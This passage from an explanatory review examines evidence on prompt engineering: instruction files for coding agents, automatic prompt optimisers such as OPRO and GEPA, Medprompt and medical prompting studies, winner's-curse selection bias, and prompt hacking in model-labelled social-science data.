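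| List of available packages | time, pytz, datetime | Not significant |

With GPT-4o, the best combination was the signature and the two examples, which produced a correct function 57.5% of the time. The worst prompt, at 47.1%, used only the request to reason. Using all five together did no better than the best pair.

Adding a function signature helped partly because it specified a requirement that the plain request had left out. Without a signature, models often got the number or order of the arguments wrong, so the function crashed when the tests called it. Someone who already states the requirements in full would gain less from adding a signature.

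The list of packages also contains information, but it didn't help. It names what the function may use without showing how, and models sometimes invented functions for unfamiliar packages. About two thirds of the tasks depended on code elsewhere in the same project, which none of the five additions supplied. All three models solved close to 90% of the tasks that needed only Python's standard library, but only 31% to 41% of those that relied on other code in the same class. The obvious next step for the harder tasks would be to paste the relevant code into the prompt.

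The signature and the examples improved test results but also led to more complex functions with more signs of poor design. The persona slightly improved the design and slightly lowered correctness, which fits the earlier finding that roles affect style more than accuracy.

### A scoring guide and the 89% claim

A rubric, or scoring guide, is another way to tell a model what the user wants. In *ArguAgent*, Kleiman, Gao and colleagues (2026) attribute 89% of the improvement in an AI system for schools to better rubrics. The system scores students' scientific arguments from 0 to 4 so that a teacher can group students of similar skill but different opinions for discussion. The researchers wrote 200 imitation student answers to the claim that all objects change shape when they collide, and human scorers rated them.

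GPT-4o-mini first scored the answers with a prompt that only defined the five levels. Its scores were 0.85 levels too high on average, most often because it counted a longer claim as reasoning. The revised prompt included rules that the human scorers had agreed on, for example that elaborating on a claim is not reasoning and that evidence counts only if the student states it. It also gave the model a series of questions to work through, starting with whether the answer contains a relevant claim.

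The table shows how well the models agreed with the human scores. In the weighted measure, 1 is perfect agreement, 0 is the agreement expected by chance, and large disagreements count more than small ones.

| Model and prompt | Weighted agreement | Same score as the humans |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, definitions only | 0.531 | 42.4% |
| GPT-4o-mini, revised prompt | 0.686 | 50.3% |
| GPT-5.1, revised prompt | 0.687 | 67.6% |
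| GPT-5.2, revised prompt | 0.708 | 68.7% |

The 89% figure refers to weighted agreement, where the revised prompt added 0.155 and the change from GPT-4o-mini to GPT-5.2 added 0.022 (these numbers give 88%). The newer model contributed more to the share of identical scores, accounting for 70% of the 26.3-point gain, and the revised prompt accounted for 7.9 points, or 30%. The prompt mostly removed the tendency to score too high, which strongly affects weighted agreement, while the newer models were better at matching the exact level.

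The split also depends on the order of the changes, because only GPT-4o-mini was tested with both prompts. If GPT-5.2 were to score 0.65 with the definitions alone, changing the model first would account for 67% of the improvement and changing the prompt for only 33%.

Kleiman and colleagues excluded from the test the 21 answers they had used to train the human scorers. But they wrote the new prompt after studying GPT-4o-mini's mistakes, apparently on the other 179 answers, and then tested it on those same 179. The prompt would therefore probably score lower on new answers, particularly on another topic. The rules still plausibly helped, because the human scorers had to hold a meeting to settle them, so a model could hardly have guessed them from the definitions.

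### Instruction files for coding agents

A coding agent is a language model connected to software that lets it read and edit files and run commands. Developers often give it standing instructions in a file named AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, which becomes part of the prompt in every session. The file typically describes the project's layout, tools and coding conventions. More than 60,000 open-source projects contain such a file.

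In *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) tested whether these files help agents solve programming tasks. They ran four combinations of agent and model, including Claude Code with Sonnet 4.5 and Codex with GPT-5.2, on 300 tasks from popular Python projects and 138 from lesser-known projects whose developers had written an instruction file. An agent solved a task if the project's code passed all the tests afterwards.

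Files written by the developers raised the success rate by 2.4 points on average. Files written by the agents themselves lowered it by 0.5 points on the popular projects and 2 points on the others. None of these changes was statistically significant. The agents' files increased the cost of a task by 20% to 23%, and the developers' files increased it by up to 19%.

The agents followed the instructions. They used uv, a tool for managing Python packages, 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it and almost never when it didn't. With a file, they also ran more tests and searched more of the project, which explains much of the extra cost. Overviews of the project's layout, which most of the files contained, did not help agents find the relevant code in fewer steps. An agent can list the folders itself, so an overview adds little new information.

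This kind of test doesn't measure everything the files are for. If a team wants its code written in a certain style or with a certain tool, an instruction can achieve that without making any more tests pass.

In *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, Khatri (2026) found no effect on correctness with newer models either. Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 solved 53.3% of tasks without the file's contents and 55.6% with them, while Codex with GPT-5.5 solved 58.8% without them and 56.9% with them. But the study had only 17 tasks, and Khatri calculated that it would miss even a 30-point effect more than 40% of the time. Detecting a 10-point effect would take 120 to 200 tasks.

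Khatri's most useful observation concerns one sentence in a project's file, which warned that the full set of tests took more than 20 minutes. With the warning in the prompt, Claude ran the full set 2.4 times per task instead of 3.7, and the average task took 34 minutes instead of 45. This result is only suggestive, because it comes from five tasks and an analysis that Khatri hadn't planned, but the warning did give the agent information it could otherwise get only by waiting.

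Instructions can help much more when they describe an unfamiliar procedure. A skill is a folder of written instructions, sometimes with scripts and templates, that an agent opens when a task calls for it. *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 combinations of model and agent software on 87 tasks, with and without skills prepared by people who knew the field. The skills raised the average success rate from 33.9% to 50.5%, and every combination improved, by 4.1 to 25.7 percentage points.

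| Field | Without skills | With skills | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural science | 42.0% | 70.8% | 28.8 |
| Cybersecurity | 29.5% | 48.4% | 18.9 |
| Office work | 40.5% | 53.0% | 12.6 |
| Software engineering | 37.6% | 49.2% | 11.6 |
| Mathematics and operations research | 45.7% | 55.4% | 9.7 |

The gains were smallest in mathematics and software engineering, which training already covers well. Three agents had success rates 8 to 12 points lower when they had to write their own skills before starting than when they had none. Sometimes the agent never opened the file it had written, and sometimes the file contained errors stated with confidence. A model can't write down knowledge it lacks, although it might do better if it wrote the file after attempting the task and seeing what went wrong.

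The 16.6-point average probably overstates what a typical skill would add. The organisers rejected candidate tasks on which skills made no measurable difference, and some skills contain working scripts as well as text. In an earlier version of the benchmark, skills lowered success rates on 16 of 84 tasks, according to *SoK* (2026), a survey of the field. The worst results came where the model already did well and the skill gave conflicting guidance.

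There is little evidence on how to write configuration files for coding agents. According to *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (2026), nobody had tested common advice, such as keeping CLAUDE.md under about 300 lines, by varying one feature at a time. A developer can test a particular file by running the same tasks with and without it, but needs to run each task several times both ways. *Cortex* (2026) cites repeated trials of a coding benchmark. For fewer than one task in five, a single run was a reliable guide to an agent's overall score.

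### Letting a program search for the prompt

Comparing two prompts on the same tasks is also the core of automatic prompt optimisation, in which a program does the rewriting as well as the testing. Most methods follow the same steps:

1. **Propose.** A language model writes several candidate prompts, based on a description of the task or some solved examples.
2. **Score.** The program runs each candidate on a set of questions with known answers.
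3. **Revise.** The language model sees the better candidates with their scores or mistakes and writes new ones. The program scores these too, and the cycle repeats.
4. **Select.** The program keeps the candidate that does best, preferably on questions that it hasn't used for revision.

A held-out set then shows how good the chosen prompt really is, because the best score among many candidates is usually partly luck.

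The scoring step uses most of the computation. Testing 20 candidates on 100 questions in each of 10 rounds requires 20,000 answers. That may be worthwhile for a prompt that will handle millions of messages, but not for one that someone will use a few times. In 2024, *Towards AI-Native Software Engineering (SE 3.0)* described such tools as complicated to set up and typically costly to use.

In *Large Language Models Are Human-Level Prompt Engineers* (2022), Zhou and colleagues used their program, Automatic Prompt Engineer (APE), to look for a better sentence than "Let's think step by step". It found one that begins "Let's work this out in a step by step way", which raised text-davinci-002's accuracy on GSM8K's school word problems from 40.7% to 43.0%.

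*Large Language Models as Optimizers* (Yang and colleagues, Google DeepMind, 2023) presents OPRO, a method that shows a language model earlier prompts with their scores and asks for a better one. On GSM8K, each round produced eight new prompts and tested each on about 260 training questions, which took roughly 2,100 answers. For Google's PaLM 2-L, the search found "Take a deep breath and work on this problem step-by-step," which scored 80.2% on the test questions, compared with 71.8% for "Let's think step by step." The prompt that APE had found for OpenAI's model scored only 58.8% on PaLM 2-L, 13 points below "Let's think step by step."

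The OPRO prompt did transfer to two other sets of mathematics problems with the same model. On BIG-Bench Hard, where OPRO had only about 50 training questions per task, accuracy was often 5 to 20 points higher on those questions than on the test questions, but most of the prompts it found still beat the human-written ones on the test questions. OPRO needs a capable model to write the candidate prompts, and a 2024 study by Zhang and colleagues found that it achieved little with small open models.

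DSPy, a programming tool that Khattab and colleagues released in 2023, searches for examples as well as wording. The developer specifies the input, the desired output and how to score it. The program then tries the task on training questions and puts its successful attempts into the prompt as solved examples. With GPT-3.5, this generally beat ordinary few-shot prompts by more than 25%. DSPy also beat the human expert in the case study by Schulhoff and colleagues described at the start.

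A model revising a prompt can learn little from a score alone. In GEPA (Agrawal et al., 2025), the model reads a record of what happened, including error messages, works out what went wrong and changes the prompt to fix it. GEPA also keeps prompts that do best on only some of the questions, since they may contain a useful rule that the best prompt overall lacks. Across four tasks, it beat a standard form of reinforcement learning, which changes the model's weights, by 10% on average, with up to 35 times fewer attempts at the tasks. Prompts that GEPA found with the small model Qwen3-8B also improved the results of GPT-4.1 mini, probably because they were mostly detailed task instructions, which are useful to any model.

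Some of the best automatically found prompts make no apparent sense. Battle and Gollapudi's *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Eccentric Automatic Prompts* (2024) compared such prompts with 60 combinations of encouraging phrases on GSM8K problems, using three open models. One winning prompt for Llama2-70B included the words "plot a course through this turbulence" and started the model's answer with "Captain's Log, Stardate". The automatic prompts usually did better than the encouraging phrases, none of which worked well across all the models.

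The starship prompt may have won by chance, because the program tried many prompts on sets of at most 100 problems, so the result is not good evidence that a starship setting improves a model's arithmetic. It does show that people are poor judges of which phrase will score best. A program that optimises only the score does not select for sensible prompts, so anyone who uses one should read the prompt it produces, especially if customers might see its effects.

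### What the developers now advise

Companies that sell language models now tend to recommend shorter prompts. Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026) reports that the company cut the system prompt of Claude Code, its coding agent, by more than 80% for models such as Claude Opus 5, with no measurable loss in its coding evaluations. A system prompt is the standing text that a developer places before anything the user types.

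One deleted rule was to write no code comments by default. This was wrong for users who wanted comments and sometimes contradicted other instructions in the same request. The new rule is to match the surrounding code. Part of the reduction came from moving text elsewhere. For instance, instructions for checking and reviewing code went into skills that the model opens when it needs them. The change therefore shows that the model can do without most of this text at the start of every session, but some of it is still in use.

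Anthropic also advises developers to use CLAUDE.md mainly for pitfalls in the code and to leave out what the model can find on its own. This agrees with the tests by Gloaguen and colleagues, in which overviews didn't help. Anthropic's advice to provide test suites and rubrics fits the evidence that models do better when given exact criteria for a good result.

OpenAI's August 2025 guide to GPT-5 likewise warns against contradictory instructions, because the model uses up reasoning trying to reconcile them. Google's November 2025 guide to Gemini 3 recommends direct, concise prompts and warns that the model may over-analyse elaborate ones written for older models. Both guides predate the companies' current models.

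The companies have differed more over examples. In 2025, Google's general advice on prompting Gemini was to always include solved examples, while OpenAI advised users of its reasoning models to try prompts without them first. Anthropic now finds that examples of how to use a tool limit what its newest models try, and suggests designing the tool so that its use is clear. Examples help with unfamiliar tasks and formats but add little to school mathematics, so whether to include them should depend on the task.

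Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code and leads its development at Anthropic, said in a July 2026 interview that the skill is now "less about prompt engineering" than about choosing a hard task and giving the model a way to check its work. He thinks that experienced programmers often specify too much, and that the "one weird trick" people look for doesn't exist. Search Engine Journal reported the interview in *Head Of Anthropic’s Claude Code Says Prompt Engineering Not That Important*.

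In Cherny's own example, Claude was to rewrite a desktop application in another programming language, run the old version, take screenshots, compare them with the new version pixel by pixel, and not stop until it was done. These instructions take only a few sentences but include a complete specification (the existing application), a test and a stopping condition. Cherny also recommends better prompting or a skill where the model struggles, so the disagreement with people who value prompt engineering is partly about the name. Cherny works for the company that sells the product and was describing individual successes, but the advice is consistent with the controlled studies.

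Cherny suggests that developers delete their custom instructions every six months and restore only those that address a repeated failure, according to Huxiu's *Claude Code创始人Boris Cherny：Opus 5可连续运行数周，编程正在被解决* (2026), a Chinese account of the interview. This is a sensible way to find rules that a newer model has made unnecessary. It works less well for rules against rare but serious mistakes, such as deleting customer data, because a few weeks without an accident don't show that the rule was useless. A line asking the model to list anything it couldn't do or check is also worth keeping, since a user can easily overlook unfinished work.

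## When do studies in medicine and science overstate the gain from prompting?

Researchers who report a gain from a new prompt have usually written the prompt, chosen the baseline and run the test themselves. They may spend weeks on the new prompt and minutes on the baseline, or try thirty prompts and report only the best. They may test a single model on a few dozen questions, or use a scoring rule that happens to suit the new prompt. All of this can exaggerate the gain, and much of it can happen without intent to mislead.

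### Missing and weak baselines

Medical studies of prompting often lack an outside baseline. *Prompt engineering paradigms for medical applications* (Zaghir, Naguib and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 114 studies from 2022 to 2024, of which 78 used hand-written prompts. Of those 78, 64% compared prompts only with each other, not with human performance, a fine-tuned model or a simpler program. None of the 13 articles from clinical journals had such a baseline.

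The review doesn't count the studies that compared their technique with a plain prompt. Ten of the reviewed studies assigned the model a role such as physician or psychiatrist, but only one measured the role's effect, and it found a negligible improvement.

A study can also include a baseline and still make a technique look better than it is. In one of their own experiments, Romanov and Niederer joined the introduction of one research article to the results and conclusion of another. They gave the document to nine models, five times each, and asked how the parts were connected. A good answer would point out that they weren't. Six of the nine models noticed the mismatch by majority vote over their five answers, and the summary table lists these six as "rescued" by voting.

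Three of the six had detected the mismatch in all five attempts, so voting could not improve their results. Across all nine models, 28 of the 45 single answers (62%) were right, compared with six of the nine majority verdicts (67%). Voting made ChatGPT-5.3-Instant's result worse. It detected the mismatch in two of five attempts, so a single answer had a 40% chance of being right, but the majority verdict was wrong.

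### Choosing the best of 20 prompts

Suppose a hospital team writes 20 prompts for sorting referral letters, and every one of them would be right 70% of the time in the long run. The team tries each prompt on the same 100 letters. The standard error of each score is √(0.70 × 0.30/100), or 4.6 points. The highest of 20 independent values from a normal distribution lies, on average, 1.87 standard errors above the mean. The winning prompt's expected score is therefore

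70 + 1.87 × 4.6 = 78.6%

which is 8.6 points better than the prompt really is.

In practice the 20 scores aren't independent, because a confusing letter will defeat most of the prompts. Luck that all the prompts share raises or lowers every score together and can't make one of them stand out. If any two scores have a correlation of ρ, the expected excess is

1.87 × 4.6 × √(1 − ρ)

With a correlation of 0.75, this is 4.3 points. A plain prompt with the same true accuracy, tested on the same letters, would score 70% on average. The team would then report a gain of about 4 points from a prompt that is no better than the plain one.

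The table gives the expected excess, in points, for other numbers of prompts and questions.

| Prompts tried | 100 questions, independent scores | 100 questions, correlation 0.75 | 1,000 questions, correlation 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5.3 | 2.7 | 0.8 |
| 20 | 8.6 | 4.3 | 1.4 |
| 100 | 11.5 | 5.7 | 1.8 |

The team then tests the winner on 100 new letters. The luck that made it the winner applied only to the old letters, so its expected score is 70% again and its expected gain over the plain prompt is zero. The measured score can still be off by several points, but it is about as likely to be too low as too high.

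*A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) explains that the bias comes from using the same labelled texts to choose the prompt and to report how well it works. The bias can arise even if the model learns nothing from the test.

Hu and Tang (2026) measured the effect with real prompts in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*. Small Qwen models wrote four new versions of their own instructions at a time, and a program kept the best one if it beat the current version on a fixed set of questions. The tasks included sorting questions by type, sorting bank customers' queries and solving GSM8K problems. When the program used 16 questions to choose, the final prompt scored 13 to 20 points higher on those questions than on 600 held-out ones. With 256 questions, the difference was 1 to 5 points.

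After the first rewrite, only 4% to 39% of the new versions were really better than the prompt they were meant to replace, so there were many chances to accept one that had scored well by luck. Stricter rules for accepting a rewrite did no better over a whole run. GEPA, the optimiser that learns from error messages, has the same problem. When it used 16 questions to choose between prompts, its own scores overstated the gain by as much as 26 points. Testing the first and last prompts on 64 unused questions removed the bias on average, though a single estimate was still off by about 6 points.

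Selection can also change which prompt people decide to use. In *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tuned prompts for eleven open models on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. They found that reporting the winning prompt's score could change the conclusion about whether tuning had beaten the default prompt.

Their remedy uses a shortlist of prompts and a separate pool of questions. A program repeatedly splits the pool in two, uses one part to give each prompt a weight and the other to score it, and averages the results. But the weights hardly favour the best prompt. With the setting used in their main experiments, a prompt that scores 80% gets only about 10% more weight than one that scores 70%, so the result is close to the average of the shortlist. Someone who plans to use only the best prompt needs that prompt's score on new questions.

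Medical studies often give too little information to judge whether the researchers chose their prompt from several they had tried. Zaghir and colleagues looked at 45 studies of prompting with few or no examples. In 22, the researchers reported results for a single prompt without explaining whether they had used extra labelled data to search for it. In five, they described such a search in detail, and in the other 18 they either did no search or reported every prompt they had tried.

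Two other systematic reviews had similar findings. *Large Language Models for Chatbot Health Advice Studies* found that 136 of 137 articles described no phase of testing prompts, and that about a third did not share all their prompts. *Large Language Models in Lung Cancer* found that 12 of 28 studies did not explicitly describe their prompting. When a study doesn't report how its prompt was chosen, readers can't tell whether the researchers tried others first. If they used the first prompt they wrote, the result has no selection bias but may understate what the model can do. If they tried many and didn't report it, the result is probably too high.

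### Medprompt and the model that overtook it

The best-known prompting result in medicine came from a team that did guard against selection. Nori, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Can Generalist Foundation Models Outcompete Special-Purpose Tuning?*, combined three existing techniques into a procedure for GPT-4 called Medprompt:

1. GPT-4 writes out its reasoning and an answer for each question in a training set. The program keeps the reasoning only if the answer is right.
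2. For each new question, the program finds the five most similar training questions and puts them in the prompt with their reasoning.
3. GPT-4 answers the new question five times, with the options in a different order each time, and the program returns the most frequent answer.

On MedQA, a set of 1,273 multiple-choice questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam, GPT-4 scored 90.2% with Medprompt, up from 81.4% with five fixed examples in an earlier study. Luck in choosing a prompt can't explain this 8.8-point gain. With this many questions, picking the best of 100 equally good prompts would add less than 3 points.

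The researchers also set aside 20% of the questions in each of nine benchmarks until they had finished designing the procedure. Average accuracy was 91.3% on those questions and 90.6% on the rest. They then tried Medprompt on exams in nursing and six other subjects, including law, accounting and electrical engineering. It beat a plain prompt by 7.3 points on average, almost the same as its 7.1-point gain in medicine.

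The way results were selected favoured Google's Med-PaLM models, which had further training on medical questions, over Medprompt. Med-PaLM's published figures came from trying several strategies and taking the best one for each benchmark, while Medprompt used the same strategy for all of them.

The MedQA baseline is the weaker part of the study. The baseline score of 81.4% came from GPT-4's first release. *From Medprompt to o1* (Nori, Usuyama and colleagues, 2024) reports that Medprompt ran on GPT-4 Turbo, a version from November 2023, so part of the gain may have come from the newer model. Medprompt also had the model answer each question five times, compared with once for the baseline, and voting among the answers accounted for 2.2 points of the improvement.

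The 2024 paper reports that a reasoning model overtook Medprompt within a year. OpenAI's o1-preview, released in September 2024, beat GPT-4 Turbo with Medprompt on almost every test when given a plain prompt.

| Test | GPT-4 Turbo with Medprompt | GPT-4o, plain prompt | o1-preview, plain prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 90.2% | 84.4% | 96.0% |
| Japanese medical licensing exam, 2024 | 92.7% | 92.7% | 98.2% |
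| Indian medical entrance exams (MedMCQA) | 79.1% | 76.4% | 83.9% |
| Professional medicine (MMLU) | 95.2% | 97.4% | 97.0% |
| Clinical knowledge (MMLU) | 95.8% | 89.1% | 93.6% |

The Japanese exam is especially useful because it was held after o1-preview's training data ends, so the model can't have memorised the answers. The researchers left out questions with images or several right answers and used the remaining 275 untranslated. With a plain prompt, even GPT-4o, which doesn't have built-in reasoning, matched the older model's Medprompt score on this exam.

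Some parts of Medprompt still helped the new model, o1-preview, but others no longer did. Including five solved examples lowered its accuracy on MedQA. A more detailed description of the task helped slightly, and a vote over several answers helped on every benchmark. The model also tended to do better when told to take its time than when the prompt described an emergency and asked for a quick answer.

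At October 2024 prices, answering all of MedQA cost about $5 with GPT-4o and solved examples (88% accuracy), $50 with GPT-4o and Medprompt (92%), and $500 with five o1-preview answers per question (96%). Medprompt could still be worth using for someone on a budget. But MedQA can no longer show much of a gain from any prompt, because some of its questions contain mistakes or lack information, and o1-preview may already have reached the highest possible score.

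### Medprompt on 36 clinical cases

A licensing question presents a tidy summary and requires one answer. Chai and Zomorrodi (2025), in *Prompt engineering does not universally improve Large Language Model performance*, instead tested Medprompt on a series of decisions about each patient in 36 teaching cases from the MSD Manual, a medical reference work. The model had to list possible diagnoses, name the immediate steps, choose tests, give a final diagnosis and recommend treatment. At each stage, it received the correct answers to the earlier ones.

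The researchers tested GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 70B, and Gemini 2.5 Flash with its thinking turned off. Each model answered three times with a plain prompt and with two versions of Medprompt, one with similar cases as examples and one with random cases. They left final diagnosis out of the comparison because all three models were already nearly perfect at it.

When Chai and Zomorrodi gave models similar cases as examples, GPT-4o's score for choosing tests rose from 30.8% to 50.7%, Llama's rose by 17.9 points and Gemini's by 13.5. But GPT-4o's score for listing possible diagnoses fell from 71.1% to 56.0%, and treatment recommendations got worse in most of the models. Measuring only the choice of tests would therefore have overstated the benefit of the examples. Similar cases were also not reliably better than random ones.

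These figures are very uncertain. Only 21 of the cases involved choosing tests, and about 30% of those were used as examples in the prompts. That left about 15 for the comparison, so a single case changes a score by nearly 7 percentage points. Only a few of the differences between prompts were statistically significant.

The way the researchers divided the cases probably made Medprompt look worse. They first asked each model to think step by step. Cases it got right went into the pool of examples, and cases it got wrong went into the test, except for some that the researchers moved to fill the pool. The test therefore favoured cases where step-by-step reasoning had already failed. Medprompt relies on such reasoning, which put it at a disadvantage, so the losses may be smaller than reported.

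The scoring could have overstated the gain from Medprompt. The main score is the share of the right options that the model selected, with no penalty for wrong ones, so a model that ordered every test on the list would score 100%. If Medprompt led the models to select more tests, their scores would rise even if their judgement did not improve. Chai and Zomorrodi put the measures that penalise wrong choices in a supplement.

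The finding that Medprompt helped most where models did worst should also be treated with caution, because a low score on about 15 cases is partly bad luck and leaves more room for improvement. A fairer study would use several hundred new cases, divide them at random, and score both the medical tests a model misses and the unnecessary ones it orders.

### One model or one wording

A study that tests a prompt on only one model can miss that the prompt makes other models perform worse. *Ensuring Safety and Trust* (2024) compared a basic prompt with a request to reason step by step, a set of safety instructions that doctors had also received, and both together. The prompts made little difference to GPT-4 and Llama 3 70B, the best models in the study. But two models with extra medical training, PMC-Llama-13B and Meditron-70B, did much worse on tests of sycophancy, a tendency to agree with the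 user, when asked to reason step by step. Combining that request with the safety instructions was no better than using one alone, and sometimes much worse.

A study that uses only one prompt template can't show whether the result depends on the wording. Alkaeed (2026), in *When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare*, tested this with 100 questions from MedMCQA and five older models: GPT-3.5, Llama 3 and three trained on medical text. One set of changes replaced medical terms with synonyms, such as "pyrexia" for "fever", and another rearranged the sentences.

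| Version of the question | Valid responses, range over five models |
|---|---|
| Original | 98.1% to 99.4% |
| Words replaced | 95.7% to 96.3% |
| Sentences rearranged | 93.2% to 94.8% |

Alkaeed treats these figures as accuracy in the conclusion, but they can't be accuracy in the usual sense. GPT-3.5 scores 99.2% on the original questions, whereas the much stronger o1-preview answered only 83.9% of MedMCQA questions correctly. The study's other measures compare the response's wording with a reference answer or check whether the model followed the requested format. Alkaeed acknowledges that a response can closely resemble the reference and still name the wrong drug.

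The abstract also warns of wrong doses and missed findings, but the results table has no count of either. Some of the changes may also have altered the meaning. One replaces "auscultation", which means listening to the body, with "stethoscope", the instrument used to do it. ClinicalBERT and BioBERT, two of the medical models, are built to analyse text rather than write replies, so it is unclear what counts as a valid response from them.

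The study is therefore weak evidence that rewording makes medical advice dangerous. It exaggerates the harm from changing a prompt, much as other studies exaggerate the benefit. Earlier work that Alkaeed cites gives clearer figures. Changing the order of the answer options lowered GPT-4's accuracy by about 2.8%. On questions about medical research, adding distracting sentences lowered Llama 2 7B's accuracy by about 20% and Mistral's by 38%, while GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 were more stable.

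### Gains that stand up better

Some gains from prompting in medicine have held up on questions that neither the models nor the prompting procedure's designers could have seen in advance. Nori and colleagues found that Medprompt and voting raised the scores of both GPT-4o and o1-preview on the new Japanese exam.

Another gain came against a strong baseline, a prompt with worked solutions that clinical experts had written for MedQA as part of the Med-PaLM 2 project. When Nori and colleagues put five of these in GPT-4's prompt, it scored 83.8%, compared with 86.9% when it used solutions it had written itself. Both prompts had five fixed examples and no voting, so they differed only in their solutions. The 3.1-point difference is slightly more than the margin of error, even if one treats the two runs as independent samples. GPT-4's solutions were longer and broke the reasoning into smaller steps,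 which may be why they worked better.

In biology and clinical records, the largest reported gains are in extracting information. Romanov and Niederer list a study in which solved examples raised the F1 score for finding medical terms in vaccine side-effect reports from 0.288 to 0.676. In another, the score for finding interactions between proteins rose from 0.303 to 0.816. Some of these gains may come only from teaching the model the expected format. There was less room for improvement where the baseline was already good. For example, repeatedly refining a prompt for pathology reports reduced the rate of major errors from 1.13% to 0.99%.

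Romanov and Niederer argue for structured prompts mainly because ordinary requests are vague. A scientist who asks a model to make a paragraph "sound more professional", for example, hasn't specified what that means. They recommend stating the field, the audience and the purpose, giving varied examples, and asking the model to quote the source so that the user can check the output. For chemistry and materials science, they show that a prompt with examples from cell biology also extracted the materials, conditions and times from passages on thin films and chromatography, but they report no measured gain.

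Their most striking result came from changing where the question appeared in the prompt. They gave GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro a methods section of 2,671 words and asked which protocol the scientists had used to create muscle cells suitable for tissue engineering. When the question came after the text, Claude identified the right protocol in none of ten attempts, GPT-5.4 in one and Gemini in three. Instead, the models usually described how the scientists had used the cells in tissue engineering. All three models did far better when the question came before the text, and the summary table reports an improvement from 0% to 100%.

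Ten attempts at one question show how consistently a model answers it, but not how often the same order would help with other questions or articles, and Google advises putting the main instruction last in Gemini prompts. The question was also ambiguous, because "suitable for tissue engineering" could refer to either protocol. A stronger baseline would ask, after the text, how the scientists made the cells before using them. If that worked equally well, the gain would come from the clearer wording rather than the question's position. A laboratory that extracts data from hundreds of articles could find out which order suits its own work by testing both on 50 articles with known answers, then checking the better one on 50 more.

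## Can the choice of prompt change the conclusion of a study?

Many researchers now use language models to produce data for studies of other subjects. The model labels thousands of texts, answers a questionnaire in place of real people, or picks items for further study, and the researcher then runs a statistical test on its output. A flawed prompt may therefore lead to a false finding about the subject of the study, such as voters or genes.

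Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, reviewed 93 papers on using language models to label texts in social science. Of these, 85 recommended the practice, at least under certain conditions, but more than half of those 85 did not address validating the model.

### From prompt to p-value

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether Conservative manifestos in Britain contain more right-wing economic statements than Labour ones, an example that Baumann and colleagues use. The study has four steps:

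1. The researcher writes a prompt asking whether a sentence is economically left-wing or right-wing, and a program inserts each sentence in turn.
2. The program turns the replies into labels, 1 for right-wing and 0 for left-wing.
3. A logistic regression relates the labels to the party: log(P/(1 − P)) = α + βx. Here P is the probability that a sentence has the right-wing label, and x is 1 for Conservative sentences and 0 for Labour ones.
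4. The software reports a p-value for β. If it is below 0.05, the researcher concludes that the parties differ.

The regression treats every label as correct. Let s be the true share of right-wing sentences, m the share of those that the model misses, and f the share of left-wing sentences that it wrongly labels right-wing. The regression then works with a share of

s × (1 − m) + (1 − s) × f

The table shows this effect in an invented study with 1,000 sentences from each party. The model always misses 10% of right-wing sentences. Its false alarm rate (f) is either 10% for both parties, or 15% for one and 5% for the other.

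| True shares (Conservative, Labour) | False alarms | Labelled shares | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40%, 40% | Equal | 42%, 42% | 1.00 |
| 40%, 40% | More for Conservatives | 45%, 39% | 0.007 |
| 45%, 39% | Equal | 46%, 41% | 0.03 |
| 45%, 39% | More for Labour | 43%, 44% | 0.65 |

Equal error rates only shrink a real difference, but unequal error rates create a false one in the second row and hide a real one in the fourth. Checking overall accuracy would not reveal the problem, because the labels are about 90% accurate in every row.

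The prompt can affect how much error rates differ between the groups a study compares. If it tells the model to count any praise of business as right-wing, false alarms will rise most for the party that praises business more often. Baumann and colleagues found signs of such uneven errors. For several models and tasks, the models' labels led to wrong conclusions more often than equally accurate labels with random errors.

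### Prompt hacking

P-hacking means trying one analysis after another until the p-value falls below 0.05, then reporting only that one. Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, describe the case of Brian Wansink's food laboratory at Cornell University. Its findings, such as that larger plates make people overeat, shaped public policy. Investigators later found that the laboratory had often sliced and reanalysed its data until significant effects appeared, and journals retracted 18 of its papers.

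Kosch and Feger (2025), in *Prompt-Hacking*, describe the same practice with prompts, "the strategic tweaking of prompts to elicit desirable outputs from LLMs". They also coin the term PARKing, for "Prompt Adjustments to Reach Known Outcomes". The practice need not be deliberate. A researcher who expects the Conservatives to be further right may take a null result as a sign that the prompt needs work, and stop revising once the expected difference appears.

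Their advice on using language models for most data analysis is "just don't do it". They argue that a statistical test is a neutral tool even when someone misuses it, but a model has biases from its training, so even careful use can't guarantee a valid result. They would allow exceptions where the benefits clearly outweigh the risks, if researchers preregister their prompts (publish them in advance) and record how they developed them.

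Their paper is an opinion piece without measurements, and they give little attention to the weaknesses of human labelling. People who label texts have biases too, and Baumann and colleagues cite evidence that changing the labellers' guidelines can shift the labels substantially. But having people relabel texts under new guidelines is slow and expensive, while trying a new prompt takes minutes.

### How often model labels lead to a wrong conclusion

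Baumann and colleagues measured the risk on 37 labelling tasks from published research, such as judging the politeness of a request or the topic of a news article. They used 18 models and five to seven prompts per task, including paraphrases. They split each task's texts into pairs of groups, for example by the author's party, by a keyword or at random. This gave 2,361 hypotheses that two groups differ. For each hypothesis, they compared the result from a model's labels with that from human labels, which they treated as the truth.

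| Source of labels | False positives | Missed effects | Effects in the wrong direction | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 25.8% | 59.1% | 15.7% | 50.3% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 25.7% | 32.4% | 5.0% | 31.6% |
| GPT-4o | 26.3% | 31.7% | 4.3% | 31.2% |
| Random labels | 8.0% | 93.0% | 4.3% | 52.6% |

False positives are given as a share of the hypotheses where the human labels showed no significant difference, and the next two columns as shares of the hypotheses where the human labels showed one. The overall risk is half the sum of the three. Larger models missed far fewer effects but produced just as many false positives. When GPT-4o's labels led to the right conclusion, the estimated size of the effect was off by 40% on average.

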